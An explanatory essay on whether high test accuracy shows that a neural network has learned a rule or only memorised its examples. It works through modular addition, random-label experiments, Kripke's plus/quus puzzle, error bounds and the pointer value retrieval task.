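# Does High Test Accuracy Show That a Neural Network Has Learned the Rule, or Only Memorised Its Examples?

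## What is the difference between memorising examples and learning a rule?

In machine learning, generalisation means giving right answers to questions that did not occur in training. Engineers measure it by holding back some examples, training the system on the rest, and counting how many of the held-back examples it gets right. But two systems can reach the same high count in different ways. One may contain a general procedure for working out the answer and the other a large store of past answers, and many systems could fall somewhere between the two.

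### Networks, training sets and modular addition

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers that encode a question, puts them through several layers of multiplication and addition, and produces numbers that encode an answer. The weights start out random. During training, a program runs the network on examples with known answers (the labels), measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many thousands of times. The examples it uses are called the training set. The engineer also keeps back some examples as a test set. Accuracy on either set is the share of answers the network gets right.

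Modular addition is a good running example because the whole task is small enough to write out in full. The task is to add two numbers, divide by a fixed number p, and keep the remainder. With p = 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96, so there are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible questions. For example, 50 + 60 gives 13, since 110 is 97 plus 13.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on this task and others like it. They gave each number to the network as an unrelated symbol, so the input doesn't show that 51 is next to 50. They trained the network on a random share of the questions and tested it on the rest, which they compare to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. With half of the table in training, the network gets 4,704 questions with answers and has to work out the other 4,705. The network was a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, with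 about 400,000 weights. That is more than forty for every question in the table, which leaves plenty of room to store answers.

### Networks can memorise labels that follow no rule

For a long time, the usual view was that memorising and generalising exclude each other. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, quote the slogan "generalization begins where memorization ends" and note that classical theory made this view precise by showing that a model without the capacity to memorise arbitrary labels is guaranteed to generalise. On this view, a network that fits its training set perfectly and also does well on new examples should lack that capacity.

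Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary image networks can memorise labels that follow no rule. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 for training and 10,000 held back, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. They then trained standard networks on these labels without changing the settings. Their version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reproduced 100% of the random labels but scored 9.78% on the held-back pictures, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the network also reached 100% on the training pictures, and it scored 85.75% on the held-back ones.

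The result also held on the larger ImageNet dataset, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A bigger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning. Training on random labels took longer than training on true ones, but only by a small constant factor. Networks also fitted pictures of pure noise.

Zhang and colleagues supported this with a proof that such storage takes relatively few weights. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples, each encoded as d numbers. The network projects the examples onto a line so that each lands on its own point, and places a hinge, where the function may change slope, just before each point. Working from left to right, one can then choose the slope after each hinge so that the function gives the assigned label at the next point. For the 4,704 training questions of modular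 addition, with 97 input slots for each of the two numbers, this takes 9,602 weights. The transformer in *Grokking* had about forty times as many.

So perfect training accuracy is not evidence that a network has learned a rule, since a network can reach it when there is no rule to learn. The experiment does not show that networks memorise when the labels make sense. Zhang and colleagues suspect that successful networks rely heavily on memorisation, but the network trained on true labels scored 85.75% on new pictures, so it must have learned something from the training pictures that also applied to the new ones.

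A network may also fail to learn a rule that its training data follow. One operation that Power and colleagues tried was the short formula x³ + xy² + y, again keeping the remainder after division by 97. Their networks memorised the training questions but did not generalise within the 100,000 training steps allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table.

### From a list to a procedure

Recall and calculation are the two ends of a range. For the question 50 + 60, with the right answer 13, the possibilities run roughly like this:

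- Recall of exact examples: 50 + 60 occurred in training with the answer 13, so the network gives 13, but if only 60 + 50 occurred it has nothing to go on.
- A table over the relevant parts of the input: if every question also carries a colour with no bearing on the sum, the network ignores it and answers a green 50 + 60 from a red one in the training set.
- Similarity to past examples: 49 + 60 = 12 and 51 + 60 = 14 both occurred in training, and the network settles on something in between.
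- A collection of partial heuristics: one part of the network favours answers below 50, because both numbers are above 48 and the total must wrap around, another favours odd answers, because two even numbers that wrap around leave an odd remainder, and enough such hints overlap only at 13.
- One procedure that works everywhere: add the numbers, and take away 97 if the total is 97 or more.

Going slightly beyond pure recall can raise test accuracy. Suppose a network stores its training answers but ignores the order of the two numbers. The full table then has 4,753 distinct entries instead of 9,409. With a random half of the table in training, about half of the blanks have their mirror image in the training set, so this network would score close to 50% on questions that were not in training, without doing any addition. Power and colleagues found that operations in which order makes no difference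 tended to need less training data than closely related ones in which it matters.

*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "case-based reasoning" for answering by similarity, though the network need not literally search a file of old examples. Under its definition, a network relies on cases if removing the training examples close to a question makes it fail on that question. If the network follows the rule, removing those examples should make little difference.

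In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues found evidence of such heuristics in language models. They examined the individual units, or neurons, that matter when a model does arithmetic, and matched many of them to narrow heuristics. Some neurons that clearly affected the answers matched no heuristic the team could name, so their list may be incomplete, or those neurons may be doing something else.

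### Why the line is hard to draw

A complete table of the 9,409 answers agrees with the rule for modular addition on every possible question, so no test made of such questions can distinguish them. If "having the rule" means more than "having all the answers", the difference must lie in something other than the answers.

Following a rule also takes some memorisation. Anyone who adds 42 and 57 column by column needs to know by heart that 2 + 7 is 9 and 4 + 5 is 9. Hu and colleagues call these small memorised pieces unit rules, and count a network as rule-based if the unit rules it needs are finite in number and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover them. This criterion works well for addition of numbers of any length, because a couple of hundred facts about single digits and carries are enough, while a table of whole sums would be infinite. It doesn't work for modular addition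 with p = 97, because the whole table has only 9,409 entries and a training set can cover them all. A network that stored every answer would therefore count as rule-based, with 9,409 unit rules.

A more natural demand is for right answers outside the range of the training examples. The philosopher Saul Kripke supplied the classic illustration of why this matters in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* retells it, that you have never added a number larger than 57, and someone now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because what you have always meant by "plus" is really "quus":

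x quus y = x + y, if both x and y are less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Your past sums fit quus as well as they fit plus. Kripke points out, in a passage reproduced in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, that the past supplied "only a finite number of examples instantiating this function". He was asking what fact about a person makes it true that they meant plus. That puzzle doesn't arise for a network on a synthetic task, because the experimenter wrote the program that produced the labels, and that program determines which answers are right. But finitely many examples still always fit more than one function.

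In the running example, we can count the tables that agree perfectly with the training set. The training set gives 4,704 answers and leaves 4,705 blanks, each of which could hold any of 97 numbers, so there are 97 to the power 4,705 such tables. That number has 9,348 digits, and exactly one of the tables is modular addition. If a trained network ends up with that one, the training answers alone did not determine the result. It also depended on the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to learn some of the functions that fit the training data rather than others.

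Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models and conclude that accuracy on held-out examples is not sufficient evidence that a model has learned a rule. To illustrate this with addition, they trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, on numbers of up to six digits, with an added component that lines up the digit columns. It answered 99.50% of new sums within that length correctly. Its accuracy fell to 58.34% on numbers with one or two more digits, and to 1.36% with three or four more. A network that had learned the rule might make more mistakes as the sums got longer, but its accuracy should decline more gradually than this.

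Still, a longer number is harder both to add and to read, and Barman and colleagues grant that their measurements do not fully separate these difficulties. When they changed only how a different model, Qwen3-0.6B, tracks digit positions, its accuracy on numbers with three or four extra digits rose from zero to 34.20%. The change contained no instructions for carrying, so at least some of the failure came from trouble lining up digits. Testing outside the range is also impossible for modular addition with its full set of 97 symbols, because the table already contains every possible question.

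Another proposal is that the rule is the shorter description. Writing out the table of 9,409 answers takes about 62,000 bits (each answer is one of 97 possibilities, or 6.6 bits). Ignoring the order of the numbers halves that. The rule takes one line of code. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a training objective in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They minimise the length of the network's own description plus the length of the training data as encoded with the network's help. Memorising the examples shortens the encoded data but makes the network's description long.

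They tried it on small formal languages, such as strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. For this language, they started an evolutionary search from a network that produces exactly the right probabilities and has a description 139 bits long. Under the description-length objective, the search stayed at 139 bits. Under a common alternative, which penalises large weights, it moved to a 600-bit network that fitted the training strings slightly better but did 11.4% worse than the optimum on the test strings.

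The shortest network is not always the correct one, however. On a harder language with nested brackets of two kinds, the same objective replaced an exact 579-bit network with a 327-bit one that was 2.0% off the optimum. On a finite sample, a network with a small error can score better than an exact one if it is enough bits shorter. A network's length also depends on the encoding chosen to describe it.

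The remaining option is to look at the mechanism and say that a network has learned the rule if its internal steps compute the answer. Hu and colleagues mention trained networks that do this by turning the two numbers into angles and adding the angles. This criterion could distinguish a lookup table from a procedure even where both give the same 9,409 answers, but applying it requires understanding the network's internals.

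### Working definitions

The *rule* is the procedure that generated the labels, and it gives the right answer for every input in the task. A *look-up table* is a stored list of answers, one for each input or for each setting of the parts of the input that determine the answer. Each such setting is a *table entry*, and *coverage* is the share of table entries that occur at least once in the training set.

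*Test accuracy* is the share of correct answers a trained network gives on examples kept out of its training. An *in-distribution test* uses examples drawn at random from the same source as the training examples, as Power and colleagues did with their table. In a *withheld-case test*, the experimenter keeps every case of one kind out of training, such as all sums in which both numbers are between 40 and 60, and tests the network only on cases of that kind.

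A network has *memorised* an answer if it would get the question wrong had the table entry for that question been missing from training. It has *learned the rule* over a stated range of inputs if its answers stay right across that range whichever entries the experimenter removes, as long as enough remain for the rule to be learnable. The test would be unfair without this last condition, which Hu and colleagues also set, because no learner could know what the symbol for 42 stands for if it never occurred in training.

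## What does a high test score prove on its own?

A perfect score on a random test sets an upper limit on how often the network is likely to be wrong. Suppose it gets a share r of all the questions from some source wrong. It answers one randomly chosen question correctly with probability 1 − r, and n independently chosen questions with probability (1 − r)^n. This is never more than e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 and solving for r gives

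r = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a network's true error rate were above 3/n, it would get all n test questions right less than one time in twenty. If it does get them all right, statisticians say "with 95% confidence" that its error rate is below 3/n. The probability that this particular network is that good may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible such a network was beforehand. Drug safety researchers call the same bound the "rule of three". *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that if none of n patients in a trial has a given side effect, the upper limit on its risk is 3/n.

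Most tests turn up a few errors. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, gives the general version. If the network makes k errors on n questions, the exact bound is the largest r at which k or fewer errors would still occur with probability 5% or more. A computer finds it from the binomial distribution, the same one that describes coin flips. There is also a rougher formula, known as a Hoeffding bound, which one can work out by hand:

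r ≤ k/n + √(ln(20) / 2n)

With 100 errors on 10,000 questions, the exact upper bound on the true error rate is about 1.2%, and the rough one is 2.2%. With no errors, the bounds are 0.03% and 1.2%, so the rough one is forty times higher than it needs to be. Langford also warns against the common practice of reporting the score plus or minus two standard deviations. With no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so this method gives a range of zero width, even though a finite test can't establish the error rate with certainty.

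### What an error rate of 0.03% allows

Suppose a network answers 10,000 test questions correctly, and each question is a string of eleven digits. The test can't rule out an error rate of 0.03%, which would mean wrong answers on 30 million of the 10^11 possible strings. Ruling out even one wrong string this way would take 300 billion random questions, three times the number needed to test every string once.

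Small error rates also add up when a task has many steps. If each step fails with probability 0.03%, independently of the others, a chain of 1,000 steps comes out right with probability 0.9997^1000, or 74%. To show that 99% of such chains succeed, a network would have to answer about 300,000 single-step questions without an error. These figures assume the highest error rate consistent with the test result, and the network's actual rate may be far lower. They also assume that errors are independent. If all the errors fall on one rare kind of step, only chains containing that step fail, and they nearly always do.

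For modular addition with p = 97, the training and test questions together make up the whole table. If a network answers all of them correctly, its error rate on the table is known to be zero rather than estimated from a sample.

### What the bound assumes

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three conditions for reading a test score as an estimate of the true error rate. The test data must be independent of the network, the examples must be independent draws from one fixed source, and there must be enough of them. The bound accounts for the third condition by widening when n is small, but the score doesn't show whether the first two hold.

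The bound does not apply to questions from a different source. That is why the addition model that Barman and colleagues trained could be nearly perfect on new sums of lengths seen in training and still do badly on longer ones.

The first condition fails when someone uses the test set to choose the network. Suppose a team trains 100 networks, each with a true error rate of 0.05%, and keeps whichever does best on 10,000 test questions. Each network has only a 0.7% chance of a perfect score. But if their errors are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one gets a perfect score, and the team would then wrongly report an error rate below 0.03%. The team can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk among the 100 candidates, which replaces ln(20) with ln(2,000) and raises the bound only to 0.076%. To do this, the team has to know how many candidates it tried.

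Another remedy is a second test set. In competitions on the platform Kaggle, entrants repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, and a separate set, used only once, determines the final ranking (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

Even when every condition holds, the bound gives only an error rate, without identifying which questions the network gets wrong. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a network should decide whether the first of two numbers is at least as large as the second (≥), but has learned to decide whether it is strictly larger (>). If each number has 20 binary digits, the two rules give different answers only for ties, which are about one pair in a million. A random test of 10,000 pairs contains no tie 99% of the time, so this network will usually score 100% even though it gets every tie wrong.

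The bound also doesn't show how the network produces its answers. The derivation above used only whether each answer was right, so the bound applies equally to a calculator, a person or a stored list. Any claim about the rule based on a score needs further assumptions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka want researchers to state these and look for evidence on them.

### When the test questions overlap with the training questions

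One such assumption is that the test questions are new. When a task has few possible questions, independent draws often repeat. If someone draws 5,000 training questions for modular addition at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, about 41% of randomly drawn test questions will already have appeared in training. The bound is still valid, because future questions from the same source would repeat at the same rate. But the score no longer measures how the network handles questions that weren't in its training set.

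Removing exact repeats isn't always enough to rule out memorisation. To prevent the network from memorising pairs, *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic* (2026) splits the ordered pairs for p = 97 into two halves, which it describes as having no overlap. No ordered pair occurs in both halves, but the split can put 50 + 60 in training and 60 + 50, which has the same answer, in the test.

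A stored table that ignores order can answer an unseen question if the same two numbers appeared in training in the opposite order. If a share f of all pairs is in training, this happens with probability f, so the table scores roughly f on unseen questions. It scores close to 50% when half of all pairs are in training and about 94% when 95% are, without doing any addition. The second score is about one point below 95% because doubles like 50 + 50 are the same in either order. A high score is therefore weakest as evidence when the training set contains a large share of all pairs.

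*Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) measured how often a network gives the same answer to a + b and b + a. Under standard training, the network did not treat the two orders as equivalent, even on its training data, until test accuracy jumped, long after it had fitted those data. So these networks did not go through a stage in which they had learned only the training table and that order doesn't matter. Other training methods changed the timing. A network perturbed during training learned that order doesn't matter as soon as it had fitted the training set.

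A direct check is to separately score the held-out pairs that have no mirror in training. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* for a small transformer with p = 113 and 20% of the pairs in training. In all ten runs, the transformer ended with at least 99.9% of the held-out pairs right. Only about a fifth of those pairs had a mirror in training, so the swap can account for only about a fifth of the score. For one set of runs with p = 61, they also used a split that keeps each training pair together with its mirror, so that no held-out pair has its mirror in training.

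Modular addition has an obvious symmetry, since swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer, but a less familiar task may have symmetries that nobody thought to look for. For language models trained on much of the web, even exact copies of test examples in the training data are hard to find.

### Baselines and failed runs

A score should also be compared with a baseline, the simplest of which is to give the most common answer every time. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained small transformers to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes from one step to the next under a fixed rule, and scored them on patterns whose outcomes were missing from training. One version got 63.1% right, which is better than a coin flip but barely better than the 62.5% this baseline gets, so the network had learned next to nothing about those patterns.

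The problem gets worse when one answer is much more common than the other. György and colleagues consider the rule "answer yes only if every digit in the string is zero". With 20 binary digits, a network that always answers no is wrong on only one of the 1,048,576 possible strings.

A second baseline finds the most similar training example, called the nearest neighbour, and copies its answer. Some of Gray's tests used parity, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd. Changing any one bit changes the answer, so if one pattern is missing from training, all its nearest neighbours have the wrong answer and the baseline scores 0%. The baseline also scores 0% on modular addition when the numbers are unrelated symbols. The closest training questions to 50 + 60 are those that share one of its numbers, such as 50 + 61, and changing one number always changes the sum.

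A score of zero for this baseline rules out only that measure of similarity. Gray notes that one can always design another measure that places the missing case close to the right answer, but only by knowing the answer already. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) proved a broader result about kernel methods, which answer by adding up weighted similarities to the training examples. If the similarity measure treats all the symbols alike, such a method needs at least some constant fraction of the whole table to do well on modular addition, however large p is. They also proved that two-layer networks with suitably constrained weights can do well with a fraction that shrinks as p grows. A high score after training on a small part of a big table is therefore good evidence that the network isn't relying on this kind of similarity. When half of a small table is used for training,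 the theorem provides little evidence either way, and it is better to run the baseline.

Researchers should also report the runs that failed. In Gray's hardest parity setting, accuracy on the missing pattern averaged 10.6% over 80 runs from different random starting weights. That average describes hardly any of the runs, because Gray counts 8 as successes and most of the others stayed near zero. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. If Gray had reported only the best of the first 80 runs, readers would not have known that most of them failed. Eight successes are enough to show that this kind of network *can* recover the missing case, which was Gray's question, but they are poor evidence of what a network trained this way will normally do.

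### Should a network be right on average or on every input?

György and colleagues think average accuracy is the wrong target for deductive tasks, where conclusions follow from given facts and rules. They want researchers to aim for *exact learning*, which means getting every possible input right. The term comes from Dana Angluin's work in the 1980s.

They observe that standard training minimises the average error over some distribution of examples. This makes sense for recognising photographs, where only the examples define a cat. In deduction, the rules are clear and every well-formed question has a definite set of correct answers. Conclusions also feed into further conclusions, so errors spread. The developer of a general-purpose system also doesn't know which questions people will ask. A system that does well under every possible distribution of questions must answer each question correctly,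 because one possible distribution consists of that question alone.

They then prove that random examples are a poor way to reach this target. If two rules disagree on a share q of inputs and the training set contains none of those inputs, it is identical under both rules, so the learner produces the same network either way and is wrong about one of them. With fewer than 1/(2q) random examples, every learner fails on at least one of the two rules with probability at least a quarter. For ≥ and > on 20-digit binary numbers, this threshold is about 524,000 examples.

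A learner with a built-in bias towards ≥ would get that rule right without any data, but standard networks have few such biases. Swapping the two numbers and reversing yes and no turns ≥ into >, so a learner that works equally well with or without either change has no bias towards one rule over the other. György and colleagues show that the same lower bound then applies to learning ≥ itself.

Far fewer examples can be enough if they are well chosen. The two comparison rules are linear, meaning that a weighted sum of the digits decides the answer. For any linear rule on d binary digits, György and colleagues prove that some set of at most 2d + 2 examples is enough to teach the rule to a learner that places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side. Two 20-digit binary numbers have 40 digits in total, so at most 82 examples are needed. However, the teacher has to know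 the rule to choose the set, and the set works only for that kind of learner.

György and colleagues also trained a transformer on small logic puzzles, with the reasoning written out step by step. Its accuracy was 1.0 on new puzzles from the same generator and 0.999 on puzzles from a different one. They count this as near-perfect but not exact.

Good average accuracy is arguably enough for most uses. If a network that sorts post by reading the addresses has an error rate of 0.03%, a few letters have to be sent on again, and it hardly matters if there is some strange address it would always misread. György and colleagues grant that current methods may lead to systems that are coherent for practically all purposes, but they argue that even unlikely mistakes become unacceptable once a system is powerful enough for a mistake to be catastrophic. That is a good argument for very low error rates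 in such systems and for checking their work, but a weaker one for perfection everywhere. Not knowing how people will use a system doesn't mean we should expect them to ask only the one question it gets wrong, unless someone is deliberately looking for that question.

People don't meet the standard of exact learning either. An accountant who adds long columns by hand occasionally makes a mistake, and nobody concludes that the accountant never learned to add. If knowing a rule required exact learning, hardly anyone would know the rule for addition.

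Occasional slips and a wrong rule can produce the same error rate on a random test. An accountant who slips on a sum will probably get it right on a second attempt. A network that learned > in place of ≥ will get every tie wrong however often we ask, so it will fail often in a task where ties are common. To find out whether the errors are scattered or all of one kind, someone has to guess the kind and test for it deliberately.

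Testing a network on every input would show whether it is always correct, but even comparing two 20-digit binary numbers involves about 1.1 trillion possible pairs. György and colleagues accept that exactness is hard to verify and suggest borrowing from formal verification, which proves properties of a program without running it on every input.

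## Can a look-up table pass the test if the training set is large enough?

Both numbers in a modular addition question affect the answer, but in many other tasks much of the input is irrelevant. In those tasks, a network with a look-up table covering every combination of the relevant parts gets a perfect score on an in-distribution test, even if some of the test inputs never appeared in training.

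In *Pointer Value Retrieval* (2021), Zhang, Raghu and colleagues asked whether their networks had learned such a table. Two of the four researchers, Chiyuan Zhang and Samy Bengio, had also worked on the experiments with randomly labelled pictures.

### The pointer task

Each input is a string of eleven digits. The first digit is the pointer, and the other ten are in positions numbered 0 to 9. The pointer gives the position where a window begins. The window contains the digit at that position and the next m digits, called neighbours. The answer is the sum of all m + 1 digits in the window modulo 10, which is the last digit of the sum.

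If the input is 3 7 1 4 8 9 2 6 5 0 2 and m = 2, the pointer is 3. Counting from 0 after the pointer, position 3 holds 8, so the window is 8, 9, 2. These digits add up to 19, so the answer is 9. The other seven digits after the pointer do not affect the answer. If the pointer were 4, the window would be 9, 2, 6 and the answer would be 7.

When m = 0, the network has nothing to add and only has to copy the right digit. A later version of the task, in *Adaptivity and Modularity for Efficient Generalization Over Task Complexity* (2023), requires the network to follow a chain of pointers until it reaches a stopping condition.

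### Why similar examples are little help

As in modular addition, changing any one digit in the window changes the answer. With 50 million random training examples, the closest one to a new input usually differs from it in two digits. If the window has one digit, copying that example's answer is correct about two-thirds of the time, because the differences mostly fall on digits outside the window. With a six-digit window, copying is correct about 16% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

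Zhang and colleagues quantified this with *noise sensitivity*, a measure from the mathematics of functions on bits. They wrote the digits as bits, drew a random string x, and flipped each bit independently with a small probability δ to get a second string y. The noise sensitivity of a function f is the probability that the flips change its value:

NS(f) = P(f(x) ≠ f(y))

A follow-up by much the same group, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, shows how to calculate it for a simpler pointer task made entirely of bits. The pointer has p bits, each window has w bits, and the windows don't overlap. If noise flips any pointer bit, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^p, the pointer leads to an unrelated window and the answer changes half the time. If the pointer survives, the answer changes only if the noise inside the window changes it. With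 parity as the answer, this takes an odd number of flips in the window, which has probability (1 − (1 − 2δ)^w)/2. Putting the two cases together gives

NS = 1/2 − 1/2 · (1 − δ)^p · (1 − 2δ)^w

The formula printed by Abbe and colleagues differs slightly because it double-counts the chance that noise reaches the window. With three pointer bits and 5% noise, the answer changes 11% of the time for a one-bit window, 19% for three bits and 27% for six. If the answer is instead the majority vote of three bits, it changes only 13% of the time, because a single flip often leaves the majority unchanged.

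This is why Zhang and colleagues mostly used the modular sum. They also tried the median, the most common digit, the minimum and the maximum, but only the modular sum became steadily more noise-sensitive, and harder to learn, as the window grew. The minimum becomes less sensitive with a longer window. The smallest of six random digits is 0 about 47% of the time, so a network could get nearly half the answers right by always answering 0.

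Zhang and colleagues conjectured that noise-sensitive functions are harder for networks to learn, and Abbe and colleagues proved a version of this. They showed that if a function is noise-sensitive enough, a fully connected network trained by a noisy form of the usual procedure does little better than guessing, unless the network or the training run is enormous. However, the theorem applies as inputs get very long, and Abbe and colleagues note that a pointer task with a short window is never noise-sensitive enough to meet its conditions. The theorem supports the general link between noise sensitivity and difficulty, but we can't use it to calculate how many examples a network needs for a window of four digits.

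### How much data the networks needed

Zhang and colleagues began with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. It had about 1.4 million weights. They used windows of one to four digits and drew between about a hundred and a million random training examples.

The MLP fitted 100% of its training examples every time. On new inputs it scored no better than chance when the training set was small, then jumped to 100% once the training set was large enough. With the four-digit window (m = 3), however, it was still at chance after training on a million examples. With ten million it learned this task too, but it had trouble fitting training sets of that size. A network that had learned the whole rule would not have this trouble, since the same rule fits any number of examples.

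They then tested two other designs, a transformer and an MLP-Mixer, and both needed less data than the MLP. A transformer can select which positions to read according to their contents. An MLP-Mixer combines information across positions with fixed learned weights, then processes every position with the same small network. Both had about 8.4 million weights, nearly six times as many as the MLP. Because a larger network has more room to memorise, Zhang and colleagues attribute needing less data to a better inductive bias rather than to size. Doubling the widths of the MLP's layers made little difference, which supports their explanation.

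The MLP-Mixer did best. Trained on up to 50 million examples, it reached 100% test accuracy with about

5 × 10^(m+3)

examples. That is 5,000 for a one-digit window and 5 million for a four-digit one, with each extra digit multiplying the amount by ten. The formula leaves out some failures, because on the hardest tasks some runs never learned even their training data, and Zhang and colleagues excluded those with training accuracy below 20%.

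### Fast and slow learners

Some runs fitted every training example and still did badly on new ones. Zhang and colleagues found pairs of runs that differed only in their random seed, where one generalised and the other didn't. The runs that generalised had usually fitted their training data quickly, while the training accuracy of the others rose slowly and smoothly to 100%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the slow runs were storing the training examples one at a time, but they don't explain why some seeds lead to faster learning than others.

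They also compared the networks' internal responses to the slow learner's training examples, using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of responses match apart from rotation and scaling. In one comparison, of MLPs trained with some windows withheld, two fast learners scored 0.91 with each other, while a fast and a slow learner scored 0.32. All of these networks answered the slow learner's training examples correctly, so the fast and slow learners produced the same answers in different ways. The score doesn't show whether the fast learners had learned the rule, because two networks that had built the same kind of look-up table might also resemble each other.

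An ordinary test was enough to separate fast from slow learners on this task, but it isn't always enough. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), language models trained from different seeds had similar accuracy on in-distribution tests but could differ widely on sentences outside the training distribution.

### How many table entries does the training set cover?

There are 10^11 possible inputs, so even 50 million examples include only one in 2,000 of them. But once we know the pointer and the digits in the window, we know the answer. There are 10 pointers and 10^(m+1) possible windows, which makes

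10 × 10^(m+1) = 10^(m+2)

table entries. For a four-digit window this comes to 100,000. Zhang and colleagues give the same count when they ask whether their networks are "simply memorizing" the answers.

Each random example has a chance of 1/10^(m+2) of landing on any particular entry. All N examples miss that entry with probability (1 − 1/10^(m+2))^N, which is very close to

e^(−N / 10^(m+2))

This is also the expected share of entries that never occur in training, and so the chance that a random test question falls on one of them. Coverage is 1 minus this share. A network with such a table answers correctly whenever the entry is there and can otherwise guess, with one chance in ten of being right. Its expected score is therefore

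1 − 0.9 × e^(−N / 10^(m+2))

With 5 × 10^(m+3) examples, each entry occurs 50 times on average. The expected share of missing entries is e^(−50), or about 2 in 10^22, so in practice the table is complete and scores 100%. A look-up table would therefore have matched the MLP-Mixer at the training-set sizes where it reached 100%.

### Four ways to learn the task

A network could treat the task in at least four ways, which need very different amounts of data:

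- A whole-input table stores each training input with its answer and has nothing to go on for any other input. It has 10^11 entries.
- A per-pointer table ignores the digits outside the window, but stores the answers for each pointer value separately. Having seen 8, 9, 2 after a pointer of 3 doesn't help when the same digits follow a pointer of 4. It has 10^(m+2) entries.
- A shared window table works out where the window is and then uses a single list for all ten pointers. It has 10^(m+1) entries.
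- The full rule finds the window and adds up its digits, whether or not that window ever occurred in training.

The expected scores below assume that the network has already worked out which digits to ignore.

| Learner | m = 3, 1 million examples | m = 3, 5 million examples | m = 5, 5 million examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-input table | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Per-pointer table | 99.996% | 100% | 45% |
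| Shared window table | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Full rule | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A high test score rules out the whole-input table, which would barely beat guessing even with 50 million examples. But that table describes the slow learners well. The slow MLP had 300,000 training examples and a three-digit window, so each of the 10,000 entries in the per-pointer table had occurred about 30 times. The MLP therefore can't have failed for lack of coverage. Most likely it had tied its answers to digits that didn't matter.

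The MLP that scored at chance with a million examples and m = 3 is a similar case. Each per-pointer entry had occurred about ten times, and a network with that table would have missed only one question in 25,000. So having enough examples to fill the table doesn't guarantee the jump in accuracy. A network also has to learn that only the window matters and that its position depends on the pointer.

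This discovery is already part of the rule. In the worked example, the digit 6 is irrelevant when the pointer is 3 but counts when the pointer is 4. A network with a per-pointer table has learned which digits to read in each case, and it applies this correctly to inputs it has never seen. A network with a shared window table goes one step further, because it treats the same digits alike wherever they occur. Both networks have therefore done more than memorise their examples, although neither has learned to add.

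With each extra digit, both kinds of window table become ten times as large, which fits the tenfold increase in data. This doesn't rule out that the networks learned to add, because longer sums are also more sensitive to noise and may take more examples to discover.

Zhang and colleagues also fixed the pointer at 0, so that the same digits always decide the answer. They report that the MLP-Mixer could then need "several order of magnitudes fewer" examples. A per-pointer table would need only ten times fewer, because it would have one list to fill instead of ten. A shared window table would need just as many examples for coverage as before, because it has only one list in both cases. Much of the data in the ordinary task must therefore go towards learning how to use the pointer.

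The size of the reduction in training data also helps show whether the network could add. With 100 times fewer than 5 × 10^(m+3) examples, there are still five examples per window, and a look-up table would score 99.4%. With 1,000 times fewer, there is one example for every two windows, and a table would score 45%. If the network scored near 100% with that little data, it can't have been looking up whole windows.

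### A result that doesn't fit the formula

One pair of fast learners, both MLP-Mixers, may have beaten the per-pointer table even with the pointer in place. According to the caption, they trained on 5 million examples with 5 neighbours (m = 5), and Zhang and colleagues describe them as generalising well. The table would need 10 million entries, so each would occur 0.5 times on average in the training set. About 61% would never occur, and the table would score about 45%, including lucky guesses.

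But the formula for the MLP-Mixer gives 5 × 10^8 examples for m = 5, which is a hundred times what these runs had and ten times the largest training set in the experiments. The caption and the formula can't both be a good guide to how much data this task needs. Luck could explain some of the gap, since the formula gives the number of examples at which accuracy reaches 100% and a good seed might do well with fewer, but it probably doesn't explain all of a hundredfold difference.

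The caption may be using "5 neighbours" to mean a window of five digits, or m = 4. Another caption is inconsistent in the same way, giving the task complexities as m = 1 and 2 and then discussing m = 3. With a five-digit window, each per-pointer entry would occur five times on average and the table would score 99.4%, so these runs would no longer be evidence against a table. They would still have succeeded with a tenth of the data the formula calls for. The caption may instead contain a misprint for 3 neighbours, for which the formula gives exactly 5 million examples. The runs would then agree with the formula, and a table would again pass.

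Even if the caption is right, the 45% depends on what happens when a six-digit window runs past the end of the string. That score holds if the window continues from position 0. If it is cut short, as in most of Abbe and colleagues' experiments, half the pointers lead to shorter windows with smaller tables, and the overall score rises to about 73%.

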